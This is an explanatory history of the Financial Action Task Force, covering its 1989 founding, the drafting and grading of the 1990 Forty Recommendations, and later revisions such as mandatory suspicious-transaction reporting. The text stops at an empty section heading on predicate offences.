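# How the Financial Action Task Force Began and Became a Permanent Standard Setter

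## What the FATF is and what existed before it

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body in Paris that writes the international rules against money laundering, terrorist financing and proliferation financing. Money laundering means disguising the criminal origin of money so that its owner can use it openly. Terrorist financing means providing or collecting money for terrorists or terrorist acts, whether or not the money has a criminal origin. Proliferation financing means providing money or financial services for the spread of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, set up the FATF in July 1989 as a temporary group to study drug money in the banking system. About 200 countries and territories have since committed to its rules, the FATF Recommendations.

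The FATF began as a response to the drug trade of the 1980s. Cocaine and heroin brought in enormous sums, much of it in cash. *Financial Action Task Force* (2019), the FATF's own anniversary history, repeats a United Nations estimate of $300 billion for worldwide trafficking proceeds in 1987. Such proceeds can't be measured directly, so the figure is an order of magnitude at best. Governments concluded that they would hurt the trade most by taking its profits. They first had to find the money, which by then was usually in a bank, often in another country.

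### How laundering works

The FATF describes money laundering in its standard, *The Forty Recommendations*, as the processing of criminal proceeds "in order to disguise their illegal origin".

Suppose a cocaine dealer takes in $50,000 a week in small notes. The dealer cannot buy a house with a suitcase of cash without inviting questions, so a cousin who runs a restaurant pays the notes into the restaurant's account at a local bank, mixed with the real takings. The restaurant then pays fake consulting invoices from a shell company that the dealer controls. A shell company has no staff or trade and exists to hold money or property in its own name. This one is registered in one foreign country and banks in another, where the law forbids bank staff to reveal who controls it. A year later the shell company lends the dealer $2 million to buy a block of flats. If a tax inspector asks where the money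 came from, the dealer can produce a loan agreement.

Selling the cocaine is the predicate offence, the crime that produced the money. Each country's law determines which crimes count as predicate offences. If a country lists only drug crimes, a corrupt official can send bribes through the same restaurant, shell company and foreign account without committing the crime of laundering.

Banks can interrupt the chain in two ways. The first is customer identification, which means establishing who the customer is and, if the customer is a company, which person owns or controls it. The bank abroad would have to find the dealer behind the shell company before it opened the account. The second is the suspicious transaction report, a notice from a bank or other business to the authorities that it suspects money is criminal. A clerk might notice, for example, that a restaurant is depositing more cash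 than its twelve tables could earn. Neither measure proves a crime, but an investigator gets a name and a reason to start looking. The dealer can avoid both measures by finding one bank that does not apply them, or one country that does not require its banks to.

### Treaties, soft law and standard setters

Governments that want other countries to tighten their rules can use a treaty or soft law. A treaty binds the states that join it under international law. To join, a government normally signs the treaty and later ratifies it, which means that it formally accepts the obligations, often after its parliament has changed national law to comply. Soft law consists of international rules that states agree to follow without a legal obligation to do so. Officials can agree on these rules at one meeting and amend them at the next, but a government that ignores them has broken no law.

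On 19 December 1988, a United Nations conference adopted the Vienna Convention (United Nations, 1988), a treaty against drug trafficking that requires its parties to make laundering drug money a crime. The treaty could take effect only 90 days after the twentieth state joined. According to the United Nations Treaty Series, it took effect on 11 November 1990, almost 23 months after adoption. The delegates had expected a delay, so they attached a resolution that urged states to ratify quickly and invited them to apply the measures provisionally in the meantime.

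Even a willing government could need longer than that. The United Kingdom already had a law against laundering drug money, but it had to pass another act before it could ratify, and that act received royal assent on 5 April 1990, according to ministers' written answer to the House of Lords in Hansard (1990). The United Kingdom ratified on 28 June 1991 and the treaty bound it from 26 September 1991, according to the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Convention against Illicit Traffic in Narcotic Drugs and Psychotropic Substances* (1992).

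The soft-law example came from the Basel Committee, a group of national banking supervisors, on 28 December 1988, nine days after Vienna. *Prevention of Criminal Use of the Banking System* (1988) set out principles that banks should follow against laundering. The principles needed no ratification, so banks could start applying them immediately. The Committee wrote that the statement "is not a legal document" and that putting it into practice would depend on national law.

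The Basel Committee is a standard setter, as the FATF would become. A standard setter writes rules for others to carry out. It has no police and cannot pass laws, so its rules take effect only when parliaments, supervisors or companies adopt them. The FATF divides its work into four parts: identifying threats to the financial system, writing standards to meet them, assessing whether countries comply, and identifying the countries that do not. It describes itself as one of the first global standard setters to monitor whether countries were carrying out their standards. That description is fair for finance, but the practice is older in other fields. International Labour Organization experts have examined governments' reports on its labour treaties since the 1920s.

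### The law in early 1989

In early 1989, a launderer's legal risk depended on where the money was. The United States had made laundering a federal crime in 1986 through the Money Laundering Control Act, whose list of predicate offences went well beyond drug crimes. The United Kingdom's Drug Trafficking Offences Act, passed the same year, covered only drug money. It criminalised helping a trafficker keep the proceeds, and it protected banks that reported suspicions to the police from claims that they had breached their contracts with customers. Some other countries had laundering laws, but many had none, and the FATF recalls that drug money would vanish into the financial system as soon as it crossed a border.

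Governments had tried to address this with agreements between pairs of countries. In April 1990, according to Hansard, British ministers told the Lords that the United Kingdom's bilateral agreements to trace, freeze and confiscate drug proceeds already included many of the forms of cooperation then under discussion. In the same answer, they conceded that no country could deal with laundering alone. An agreement between two countries does not cover an account in a third, so a careful launderer would put the money there.

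Bank secrecy made investigations harder. Banks everywhere owe their customers some confidentiality, but certain countries had made breaching it a crime. In Switzerland, for instance, it had been an offence since 1934 for bank staff to disclose a customer's affairs. Such laws stopped bankers from reporting their suspicions about customers to the police, and made it harder for foreign investigators to get account records. A judge could often lift secrecy for a criminal case, but commonly only if the conduct was a crime in both countries. Where laundering was not a crime, an investigator who could show a series of unusual transfers, but could not yet prove the drug sale behind them, had little basis for a request.

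On paper, the United Nations' Vienna Convention dealt with much of this. Article 3 requires each party to make it a crime to convert or transfer property, knowing that it comes from a drug offence, in order to hide its origin or help an offender escape the consequences. Parties must also make it a crime to disguise the property's source, location, movement or ownership. Their duty to criminalise acquiring, possessing or using such property is subject to their constitutional principles and the basic concepts of their legal systems. Because knowledge is hard to prove, the convention allows courts to infer it from "objective factual circumstances". A court could therefore infer that the cousin who banks $50,000 a week for a twelve-table restaurant knows where the money comes from. Article 5 requires parties to empower their courts or other authorities to obtain or seize bank records, and parties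 may not refuse on the ground of bank secrecy.

The Convention had two omissions that mattered later. It covers only the proceeds of drug crimes, not those of fraud, bribery or extortion. It also has separate articles on commercial carriers and the mails, but none of its 34 articles is devoted to what banks must do to keep criminal money out. The laundering offence requires knowledge that the property came from a drug crime, so a bank that asked its customers no questions had a reasonable chance of not committing it.

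The Basel principles cover much that the Convention left open, and they apply to money from any crime. Under them, banks should make "reasonable efforts to determine the true identity" of everyone who asks for their services, find out who owns the accounts, and refuse significant business to customers who will not show evidence of who they are. Banks should also train staff, keep internal records of transactions and, if need be, extend their internal audits to test whether the rules are working. The supervisors' main job was the soundness of banks, and some had no direct responsibility for laundering. Their reasons were mostly about the risks to banks. They argued that a bank found dealing with criminals, even unwittingly, could lose the public's confidence, and that criminals with a hold on its officers could defraud it.

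The Basel Committee did not ask banks to report suspicious transactions. Banks were to cooperate with the police only as far as local confidentiality rules allowed, which left bank secrecy unchanged. A bank with good grounds to presume that a deposit came from crime should take lawful steps such as refusing help, ending the relationship, or closing or freezing the account. The supervisors promised to "recommend and encourage" these practices where their powers allowed and to commend them to supervisors elsewhere, but they set up no procedure for checking whether banks followed the guidance.

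Experience already gave some reason to doubt that encouragement would be enough. In June 1980 the Council of Europe, an organisation of European states separate from the European Community, had adopted a recommendation on funds of criminal origin, and its ministers had written that banks could play a "highly effective preventive role". Eight years later the Basel Committee still described efforts to keep criminal money out of banks as largely the work of national agencies.

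Together, the two December texts would have done little to hinder the dealer in the example. In early 1989 a conscientious local bank would have asked the cousin for identification. A suspicious manager could have closed the account, but neither text required the bank to warn the police, and the cousin could have gone to another bank. The foreign account was safe as long as the country that held it stayed out of the Vienna Convention, which was not yet in force anywhere. When the G7 leaders created the FATF that July, its first instruction, as the Commonwealth Secretariat reproduces it, was "to assess the results of co-operation already undertaken", although there had been little co-operation by then.

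### The FATF today

The FATF lists 38 member countries on its website, including Russia, whose membership it suspended on 24 February 2023. The European Commission and the Gulf Co-operation Council are also members, according to Digital Watch's *Financial Action Task Force*, which brings the total to 40. The FATF began with 16 members and had 26 when it revised its standard, according to a note in FATF (1996). Nine FATF-style regional bodies apply the same standard and evaluate their own members against it, extending the network to more than 200 jurisdictions (FATF 2026). The plenary, the meeting of all members, decides by consensus and normally meets three times a year. The FATF's secretariat is at the Paris headquarters of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), but the FATF is independent of the OECD. The plenary chose Giles Thomson of the United Kingdom as President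 in February 2026, and he began a fixed two-year term on 1 July, the FATF announced. The FATF is still not based on a treaty. Its founding act is a very short paragraph in the economic declaration of the 1989 summit, according to *Financial Action Task Force Mandate 2012–2020*. The FATF's best-known instrument is listing, the public naming of countries whose controls it judges seriously deficient. At the October 2026 plenary, it removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco from the milder of its two lists and kept Iran, North Korea and Myanmar on the more serious one, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026).

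### Dates

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| July 1989 | G7 summit in Paris creates the FATF |
| April 1990 | Publication of the first report, with the Forty Recommendations |
| 1991 | FATF begins monitoring its members' compliance |
| 1992 | FATF creates its secretariat |
| 1994 | Renewal of the mandate to 1999 |
| June 1996 | FATF revises the Forty Recommendations |
| 1999 | Renewal of the mandate to 2004 |
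| October 2001 | Special Recommendations on terrorist financing |
| 2003 | Second revision of the Forty Recommendations |
| 2004 | Renewal of the mandate to 2012 |
| February 2012 | Third revision; merger with the Special Recommendations; addition of proliferation financing |
| 2012 | Renewal of the mandate to 2020 |
| April 2019 | Ministers give the FATF an open-ended mandate |
| February 2023 | FATF suspends Russia's membership |
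| July 2026 | Giles Thomson becomes President of the FATF |

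## Convening the task force in 1989

The leaders of the G7 and the president of the European Commission met in Paris from 14 to 16 July 1989 and issued an Economic Declaration of 56 numbered paragraphs. The text archived online by the American Presidency Project has two paragraphs on drugs near the end. The leaders listed eight measures in those paragraphs, including the conversion of illicit crops and prompt ratification of the Vienna Convention, and the last was to "convene a financial action task force".

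### The mandate

The leaders asked the group to assess what existing cooperation had done to keep launderers out of the banking system, and to "consider additional preventive efforts in this field", including legal changes that would help courts and prosecutors in different countries assist one another. France was to call the first meeting, and the group was to finish its report by April 1990.

Neither task involved writing rules for governments or checking whether they followed them. The leaders did not mention a secretariat, a budget, a lead ministry or any work after April 1990. Joining was easy to agree to because it committed a government to little more than sending experts to some meetings.

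People soon used stronger verbs to describe the group. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, was due to tell the House of Commons on 17 July that it would "investigate, and recommend measures to prevent money laundering", according to her draft, the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Prime Minister's Statement on the Economic Summit in Paris* (1989). The Los Angeles Times also expected recommendations by April in *Summit Stresses Ecological Threat*. By September, the lawyer Bruce Zagaris (1989) treated April as the end of only a first phase in *G-7 Financial Action Task Force Prepares for Recommendations*. Thirty years later, the FATF recalled that the leaders had told it to set out the measures that "needed to be taken".

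Recommending measures goes only slightly beyond considering them, since experts who study a problem for nine months will normally propose something. The leaders in Paris did not ask for a permanent body to set standards and examine countries against them, which is a much larger undertaking.

### What France, the United States and Britain wanted

The officials who prepare G7 summits for their leaders, known as sherpas, arranged their first full meeting for 25 and 26 February, according to *Paris Economic Summit*, a British minute to Thatcher (Wicks, 1989).

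The proposal for the group seems to have come from France. President François Mitterrand wrote to Thatcher about the summit agenda. The Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *France* summarizes the letter as being about international financial transactions, with problems of transparency, control and money laundering. The foundation's *G7* lists a second message, on laundering and drugs. British officials were soon writing to one another about a "Mitterrand Initiative on Money Laundering and Drugs", the heading of a Foreign Office minute in the same collection. If the summaries are reliable, Mitterrand started from the opacity of international finance in general. The leaders settled on the narrower problem of drug money in banks and dealt with insider trading separately.

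*Anti-money laundering*, by the Swiss campaign group Public Eye, also describes the FATF as a French initiative with American support. Christine Jojarth, a scholar at Stanford University, instead credits the United States with making laundering an international issue. Both can be right, because the United States had been pressing the issue for years and France, as host of the summit, could put forward a specific proposal.

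The United States also had a more forceful plan of its own, the Kerry Amendment, named after Senator John Kerry. It became law in November 1988 as section 4702 of the Anti-Drug Abuse Act. GAO's *Money Laundering* (1991), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, describes its terms. The Treasury had to negotiate agreements with countries whose banks did business in US currency. Those banks would record dollar cash transactions above $10,000, and American investigators could obtain the records. If a country's banks handled drug money and its government would not negotiate in good faith, the president had to impose penalties, unless he waived them in the national interest. The harshest penalty would bar the country's banks from holding accounts at American banks and from using dollar clearing, the system through which banks settle payments in dollars.

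The Treasury had little faith in sanctions. Its officials thought it "virtually impossible to enforce sanctions", because a bank could route its business through other countries. In 1989 they argued that too much pressure might backfire and that they would get more from diplomacy and international forums. They had begun with about 60 candidate countries, cut the list to 18, and later raised it to 21. By November 1990 they had one signed agreement, with Venezuela. The section in charge had one permanent full-time employee.

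GAO examined both the amendment and the FATF and did not say that one led to the other, but an indirect link is plausible. Soon after the act passed, American embassies informed the governments of the OECD countries about it, so the other six summit governments knew they might face American demands backed by a threat to their banks' dollar business. A joint group would at least let them help write the rules, and it would give the Treasury the kind of forum it preferred. This explanation fits the dates but is inferred from them.

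The American delegation came from the Treasury, the Justice and State Departments and the Federal Reserve. According to a State Department study that GAO cites, the delegation had three aims: support for ratifying the Vienna Convention, national laws that made laundering a crime and allowed the seizure of drug assets, and broad cooperation in exchanging financial information. Only the third comes close to the Kerry Amendment, and it lacked the amendment's $10,000 threshold and sanctions.

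Britain had been interested in preventing the laundering of drug money for some time. The Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *G7* includes a minute on the subject that officials wrote before an earlier summit, probably Toronto in 1988. Britain had its own laundering law, and Hansard records John Major, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, telling the Commons that it also had bilateral agreements on drug proceeds with 13 countries by April 1990. Negotiating with each country separately was slow, but a common text could bring many governments to roughly the same position at once, with little change needed in Britain.

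### A new group or an existing body

On other issues, the summit leaders were wary of creating new institutions. According to Thatcher's draft statement, they preferred to address developing countries' debts through existing financial institutions "rather than by creating new bodies or structures". They also wanted to strengthen the existing United Nations environment programme. They did not explain in the declaration why they treated laundering differently, but each of the existing bodies lacked something.

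The United Nations had nearly universal membership, but its new treaty was not yet in force and hardly dealt with the duties of banks. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) had broad membership and good financial statistics, but it did not work on criminal law. The Basel Committee understood banks, but its members were supervisors and central bankers, who could not create a criminal offence, lift bank secrecy or instruct a prosecutor to help a foreign colleague.

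A new group could bring all these specialists together, and a temporary one would cost little. But it would start without staff, money or legal standing, and countries outside it would have no obligations to it. The governments eased the lack of staff by drawing on existing institutions. Major told the Commons that experts from the OECD, the IMF and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a Basel-based bank for central banks, had contributed to the work.

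The leaders also left open which ministries would be in charge. In practice finance ministries took the lead, and justice officials did much of the legal work. The mandate was about banks, and finance ministries were closer to bank regulators. But justice ministries also had a case for leading, since they controlled criminal law, confiscation and the exchange of evidence, and the mandate's one example of further measures concerned judicial assistance. Finance ministers approved the final report. In Switzerland the government had its finance and justice departments publish it together, according to summaries of Swiss government papers at Dodis, the country's archive of diplomatic documents.

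### The eight invited countries

The G7 leaders opened the task force to "other countries interested in these problems". Seven governments would have agreed faster than fifteen, but stricter rules for their own banks might not have affected a drug dealer's shell company with an account elsewhere. Eight more countries joined: Australia, Austria, Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. With the G7 and the European Commission, that made 16 members.

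The group explained the choice of additional countries in its first report, which Switzerland's banking supervisor, the Eidgenössische Bankenkommission, reprinted in full in *EBK Bulletin 20* (1990). These countries were to bring expertise and the views of governments that were particularly concerned about laundering or had experience fighting it. Many countries could have fit that description, but the list looks less arbitrary when compared with the membership of the Basel Committee. All twelve of the committee's countries were in the new group, and only Australia, Austria and Spain came from outside the committee. The summit governments had, in effect, turned mostly to countries whose bank supervisors they already met regularly.

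The members included no Caribbean banking centre and no country that grew coca or opium for export, although the declaration's other drug measures dealt at length with producer countries. All 15 countries were rich or fairly rich, and their officials were used to working together. This made agreement easier, but the group still had to persuade other countries.

Switzerland was the most significant invited country. It held a great deal of foreign money, protected by its secrecy law, and its government had recently faced a run of scandals. In 1986 the government used emergency powers when Ferdinand Marcos, the fallen dictator of the Philippines, tried to withdraw a fortune from a Swiss bank. Then came the Pizza Connection and the Lebanon Connection, two cases of laundering for international drug gangs, and the justice minister, Elisabeth Kopp, had to resign. According to Public Eye, American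 and Australian supervisors were among those who called the country an "unregulated offshore centre".

The Swiss government sent parliament a bill against money laundering in June 1989, a month before the summit, so the FATF cannot have caused it. Parliament passed the bill on 23 March 1990, and it took effect on 1 August. Switzerland could still use a seat in the group to show that it was cooperating and to press rival financial centres to accept the burdens it was about to place on its own banks.

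Including Switzerland gave the G7 access to a country where launderers kept money and whose banks had been formally committed to checking their customers' identity since the late 1970s. Public Eye credits Switzerland with bringing customer identification to the group, the United States with routine checks on cash imports above $10,000, and Britain with a system for reporting suspicious transactions.

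The text had to be acceptable to governments that protected bank secrecy, especially those of Switzerland and Luxembourg, and it is hard to judge how much this weakened the result. The Eidgenössische Bankenkommission calculated that Switzerland would meet most of the recommendations as soon as its new law took effect. It saw work left to do on money changers and other unsupervised businesses, and possibly on a legal basis for banks to report suspicions to prosecutors, which it described as a right rather than a duty. Switzerland was probably this close to complying partly because it had moved a long way and partly because the group had not asked for very much. Switzerland did not bring a broader anti-laundering act into force until 1998.

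The invited countries also gained a larger role than France seems to have planned. According to the Dodis summary of a Swiss letter of 15 February 1990, the French presidency "now" accepted that all fifteen countries should set the recommendations. The wording suggests that France had earlier wanted the G7 to keep that decision, which would have made Switzerland and the other seven invited countries advisers to a G7 project. Because they helped set the recommendations instead, they would find it harder to disown them.

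### The work of the group

The task force first met on 18 September 1989, two months after the summit. Denis Samuel-Lajeunesse of France was its president until 1991. Over the following months, more than 130 experts from ministries, police, customs services and bank supervisors took part. They met several times in Paris and once in Washington.

The members divided the work among three groups, all with chairs from G7 countries. The first, under a British chair, studied the extent and methods of laundering. The second, under an American chair, handled legal questions, and the third, under an Italian chair, handled administrative and financial cooperation. Each group wrote a long report, and the task force drew on all three for a final text that surveyed the problem, reviewed existing laws and treaties, and ended with forty recommendations. The members adopted it in English on 7 February 1990,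 less than five months after they first met.

The experts who took part thought the process itself had already been useful. Investigators and officials who might later need one another's help had met, and the members had compared their national systems in detail. The experts offered no cases to support this judgement, but it is believable, since a request for bank records moves faster when the sender knows whom to call.

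### Estimating the drug money

The first working group had to find out how much drug money there was. The most direct method was to look for it in the statistics on bank deposits and international payments, and the task force asked the IMF and the BIS to try. Such statistics contain an item called "errors and omissions" for flows that nobody can account for, which might include drug money. The IMF and the BIS reported that bank deposits might well include a substantial amount of drug money, but that it was probably a small percentage of the total and could not be isolated. Their data on offshore centres were also incomplete.

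So the experts worked backwards from the drugs, in three ways:

- **Production.** They took estimates of the world's drug output and multiplied by retail prices. The United Nations figure of $300 billion for 1987 belongs here, and the group called it very uncertain. The method also could not show which countries the money passed through.
- **Consumption.** They estimated how much drug users needed. This depended on surveys, in which people have good reason not to admit to a crime and which may miss many addicts altogether.
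- **Seizures.** They took the quantity of drugs that the authorities had seized and assumed that it was a fixed share of the supply. The share ran from 5 to 20 per cent, depending on the drug, with a weighted average of about 10 per cent.

The third method is very sensitive to the assumed share. If police seized ten tonnes of a drug in a year and that was 10 per cent of the supply, the supply was 100 tonnes. At 5 per cent it was 200 tonnes, and at 20 per cent only 50. No one can observe the true share, because that would require knowing how much the police missed.

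Using these methods, the group estimated that sales of cocaine, heroin and cannabis in the United States and Europe came to about $122 billion a year. It judged that 50 to 70 per cent of this, or about $61 billion to $85 billion, might be available for laundering or investment. It gave the result as a single figure, $85 billion a year, which was the top of that range.

The article *Money-Laundering* later questioned the estimate's assumption that police intercept a tenth of the trade, and criticised its use of street prices. A street price includes the earnings of every small dealer, many of whom spend their cash on rent and food without needing to launder it. The task force knew this, and noted that some dealers swapped drugs for stolen goods. It deducted 30 to 50 per cent to allow for such things, but the width of that range suggests the deduction was itself largely a guess.

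The cannabis estimate is another source of doubt. American estimates in the report put street sales at $29 billion for cocaine, $10 billion for heroin and $67 billion for cannabis. Cannabis makes up nearly two thirds of that total, but the experts found its harvest extremely difficult to measure because it grows wild in many places.

The case for acting was the same whether the true figure was $40 billion or $85 billion. The weak estimate mattered more in later years, because without a sound starting figure governments could not tell whether the FATF's measures had reduced the amount of money laundered.

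### Approval and publication

The finance ministers approved the report in writing, without meeting to discuss it. The Swiss cabinet, for example, took note of it on 19 March 1990 and authorised its finance minister to send the country's consent. The fifteen governments began releasing it on 19 April, within the deadline the leaders had set in Paris.

On the same day, Major told the Commons that the British government fully endorsed the recommendations, while acknowledging that they had "no formal legal status". He said the priority was for all participating countries to carry them out. In July, at their next summit in Houston, the G7 leaders committed their countries to do so in full and invited others to follow. They also kept the task force going for a second year to help put the recommendations into practice and assess progress.

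## Writing the first standard and revising it

Fifteen governments had to accept every one of the forty recommendations that finance ministers approved in early 1990. Some had already made money laundering a crime, while others could still prosecute a banker who told the police about a customer. The drafters reached a common text mainly by making some recommendations stricter than others, and the FATF tightened much of the wording in later revisions.

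### The four parts of the 1990 text

The FATF (1990) presented its recommendations as ways to improve national laws, give the financial system a larger role and strengthen international cooperation. A short general framework comes before these subjects.

Under the general framework (Recommendations 1 to 3), each country should ratify and carry out the Vienna Convention, prevent its secrecy laws from obstructing the recommendations, and cooperate more with other countries on investigations, prosecutions and extradition. The secrecy recommendation was milder than it looks, because Switzerland and Luxembourg could keep bank secrecy if it did not obstruct the other recommendations, several of which were optional.

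**Criminal law (4 to 8).** Each country should make it a crime to launder drug money, and consider doing the same for the proceeds of other crimes. The offence should apply at least to people who know where the money came from, and courts should be able to infer that knowledge from the circumstances. Companies should be criminally liable where possible. Courts should be able to confiscate laundered property or other property of equal value, so a dealer who had spent the drug money could still lose a house bought with honest earnings.

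**The financial system (9 to 29).** More than half of the text is about banks and similar businesses. These businesses should identify their customers, keep records, look closely at unusual transactions, train their staff and apply the same rules in their foreign branches. Supervisors should check that they do. The five-year minimum for keeping records mattered because investigations often begin long after the transactions. If investigators began looking into the restaurant three years after the cousin's first deposit, the bank would still have the records.

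These rules also applied to financial businesses other than banks, but the drafters did not agree on a list of those businesses. An FATF working group later admitted that in its first two years the FATF had, "consciously or unconsciously", concentrated on banks.

Recommendations 30 to 40 cover international cooperation. Under them, governments should exchange information about cash flows and suspicious transactions, obtain evidence for one another, freeze and confiscate property at another country's request, and extradite launderers where possible.

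### How the drafters graded the wording

All forty recommendations are soft law and nearly all use the word "should", but they differ a great deal in strength. In the table below, a recommendation is firm if it names something definite that countries or banks should do. It is flexible if it offers a choice or limits the duty with words such as "where possible". It is tentative if it asks only for study, effort or encouragement.

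| Part | Firm | Flexible | Tentative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General framework (1–3) | 1, 2 | 3 | none |
| Criminal law (4–8) | 4, 6, 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Financial system (9–29) | 9, 12–15, 19–21, 26, 28, 29 | 10, 16–18, 22, 27 | 11, 23–25 |
| International cooperation (30–40) | 34, 37, 38 | 31, 40 | 30, 32, 33, 35, 36, 39 |
| Total | 19 | 10 | 11 |

The count involves some judgement. Recommendation 31, for example, proposes that international bodies collect information on laundering methods but does not specify which bodies. Another reader might move three or four items to a different column, but only about half of the text would still be firm.

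The firm items include the ban on anonymous accounts and the five-year rule for records. Many banks already did something similar, so their governments could easily agree to these items. The drafters still left the method open. A country could impose customer identification by law, by regulation or through an agreement among its banks, which suited Switzerland because it already had such an agreement.

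The most important choice the recommendations left to governments was about reporting. Banks were to be "permitted or required" to report their suspicions, so a government could comply by making reporting either voluntary or mandatory.

Two of the tentative items asked countries to study ways of detecting cash at their borders and to consider a system in which banks would report every large cash transaction to a central agency. Members disagreed about whether central reporting was worth the trouble. Australia and the United States already had such systems. In Australia, banks and other cash dealers had to report every cash transaction of $10,000 or more. Britain preferred to spend its investigators' time on transactions that somebody had found suspicious. The drafters could not choose between these approaches, so they asked countries only to consider central reporting.

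International cooperation has the weakest wording, with only three firm items out of eleven. That is surprising, because the G7 leaders had singled out judicial assistance in the mandate. The FATF may have had less need to write its own provisions because the Vienna Convention already had detailed articles on extradition and legal assistance.

The grading soon made compliance harder to assess. In 1991 the FATF tried to establish how far its members had carried out the 24 recommendations on financial matters, numbers 9 to 32, and found that it could assess only 18 of them. Six of the 24 are tentative in the table above, though they may not be the same six that the FATF could not assess. Tentative recommendations are difficult to assess because a government that has promised only to consider something can hardly fail to do so.

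### Interpretative notes

By early 1992 the members had reasons to change the Forty Recommendations. Banks had tightened their controls, and launderers were shipping more cash across borders and turning to currency exchanges and other businesses with fewer rules. In January, officials from five member countries spent two days reviewing laundering methods with Interpol and the Customs Cooperation Council, an international body of customs services. Nine members then submitted recent cases. The group found more complicated versions of old methods but no truly new ones. Two working groups began to discuss additions to the Recommendations.

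In February the plenary decided not to add any recommendations for the time being. Many members were still putting the original forty into law, according to the FATF's *Annual Report 1991-1992* (1992), and the plenary did not want to interfere with that work. Instead, it asked the working groups to write interpretative notes, which explain how members should read a recommendation. The FATF insisted that these notes did not add to the recommendations or change their scope or substance.

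That is hard to accept. In 1990 the FATF had asked countries to consider extending the laundering offence to other crimes. The narrowest option was to add only crimes linked to drugs, but the note on that recommendation omits it and lists only broader ones. The recommendation on cash at borders now also covered gems and precious metals. Two further notes, on shell companies and on postponing arrests so that police could follow the money, were not attached to any recommendation.

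A note could also weaken a recommendation. Under Recommendation 29, supervisors should take the necessary measures to stop criminals from gaining control of banks. According to its note, this did not require regular reviews of the people who held controlling stakes. The FATF merely considered it desirable to check whether they were suitable.

The members could not agree on everything even in this form. Some lawyers set up shell companies for launderers or passed money through their own client accounts, then refused to answer questions, citing lawyer-client confidentiality. The legal working group thought investigators should be able to challenge false claims of confidentiality, but its members did not agree to put that into a note. In the notes, the members dealt with only part of the problem, by asking banks to find out whom a lawyer was acting for. A British Treasury minister nevertheless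 told the Commons that the notes dealt with "the use of lawyers as nominees for illegal entities" (Hansard, 1992).

The financial working group also saw a good case for licensing and regulating every financial business outside banking. But it concluded that this would cost too much, and that governments could not realistically be expected to set up full supervision just to prevent laundering.

The notes let the FATF respond within months and gave members time to get used to an idea before it entered the main text. From the start, the FATF planned to consider promoting some notes to full recommendations within two years, but this took four. However, a parliament or bank working from the forty recommendations alone could misjudge what the FATF now expected. By 2012 the FATF had abandoned the claim that notes changed nothing, and its standard now consists of the Recommendations, the notes and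 the definitions in a glossary.

### The review of 1995 and 1996

The FATF reopened the main text in 1995, when the United States held its presidency. It sent all members a questionnaire about what to change, then settled on nine substantive points, including reporting and predicate offences. The short agenda probably helped, because if every recommendation had been open, a government that disliked one change could have asked for a concession elsewhere, which might have weakened the firm items of 1990.

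The FATF also held its first forum with the financial industry, which would have to do most of the work of applying the rules. In 1990 governments had written rules for banks largely without the banks' participation.

In March 1996, Zagaris expected FATF members to finish reviewing the 40 Recommendations by June and to extend the laundering offence to the proceeds of any serious crime (*FATF Review of 40 Recommendations Will Extend Predicate Offenses to All Serious Crimes*, 1996).

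The members finished in June. They added a recommendation on technologies that might help customers stay anonymous and another on shell companies, the subject of a 1992 note. They kept the total at forty by merging some recommendations and dropping others. They also endorsed controlled delivery, in which police let suspect money travel on so they can see who collects it.

The FATF released the revised text with its annual report. It also published its survey of laundering methods for the first time, according to *FATF Updates Anti Money Laundering Standards* (1996), a press release from FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit. Four years earlier, the FATF had kept even its members' lists of vulnerable businesses confidential.

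In the second round of mutual evaluations, which ran until 1999, experts still assessed members against the 1990 recommendations rather than the new text, according to the FATF's review of the two rounds. This gave governments time to change their laws, but it also meant that for three years the FATF did not assess its members against the standard it recommended.

### How reporting became a duty

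In 1990, a bank that suspected a customer might be required to tell the authorities, allowed to tell them, or committing a crime if it did, depending on the country. Recommendation 16 called on countries to require or permit banks to report, and to legally protect banks and their staff who reported in good faith. This was a real change for countries with strict secrecy, but governments could still leave the decision to report to the banks.

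The drafters then had to say what a bank should do if it was not required to report its suspicions about a customer and chose not to. Under Recommendation 19, it should refuse to help the customer, end the relationship and close the accounts. The Basel Committee had given banks similar advice. In the restaurant example, this would alert the cousin that someone had become suspicious without informing the police.

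By mid-1992, about a quarter of the FATF's members required banks to report suspicious transactions. Others only allowed such reports, and some still prohibited them, although the 1990 text called on members at least to permit them. The FATF already preferred mandatory reporting. In its first evaluations, it described compulsory reporting in France as part of a model system and told Sweden that mandatory reporting was "an essential requirement in combating money laundering".

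The European Community moved faster than the FATF to require reporting. In 1990 the European Parliament called for mandatory reporting in its amendments to a draft Community directive on laundering, which member states would have to put into effect. The Community adopted the directive, including a duty to report, in June 1991. Through the Community and the associated European Economic Area, 18 of the FATF's 26 member governments were due to comply before 1 January 1993. So when the FATF reviewed its text three years later, most of its members already had this duty or should have.

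The 1996 revision removed the choice of whether to report suspicions. Under the new Recommendation 15, financial institutions "should be required" to report them promptly. The FATF's reasons included fair competition between banks. Reporting costs money, because staff must examine transactions and write reports, and it may drive away customers who value their privacy. In a voluntary system, a bank that reports can therefore lose business to one that doesn't. Banks in a country that makes reporting compulsory face the same disadvantage against banks in a country that doesn't. Requiring all banks to report removes much of this disadvantage. The FATF also dropped the old Recommendation 19, because banks were no longer supposed to be able to close an account without reporting their suspicions.

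Some members took several more years to require reports. Switzerland gave its banks a right to report in 1994 and made reporting a duty in 1998. Canada, a founding member and part of the G7, did not require reports until 2001.

Banks with a clear duty to report suspicious transactions could still find an excuse not to. A customer could say that a suspicious transfer was only about avoiding tax, and because tax evasion was not a predicate offence in many countries, the bank might decide that it had nothing to report. On 2 July 1999 the FATF adopted an interpretative note under which banks should report suspicious transactions even if they also seem to involve tax. The note appears in *Financial Action Task Force on Money Laundering*, a copy of the standard published by OHR, the international office that oversees the peace settlement in Bosnia and Herzegovina.

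In 2003 the FATF extended the reporting duty to cases in which a bank has reasonable grounds for suspicion, so a bank cannot defend itself by showing that its staff missed obvious warning signs. Banks now had to send their reports to a financial intelligence unit, a national office that receives and analyses them. Recommendation 20 of the 2012 text contains this duty and requires countries to impose it by law.

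### Which crimes count

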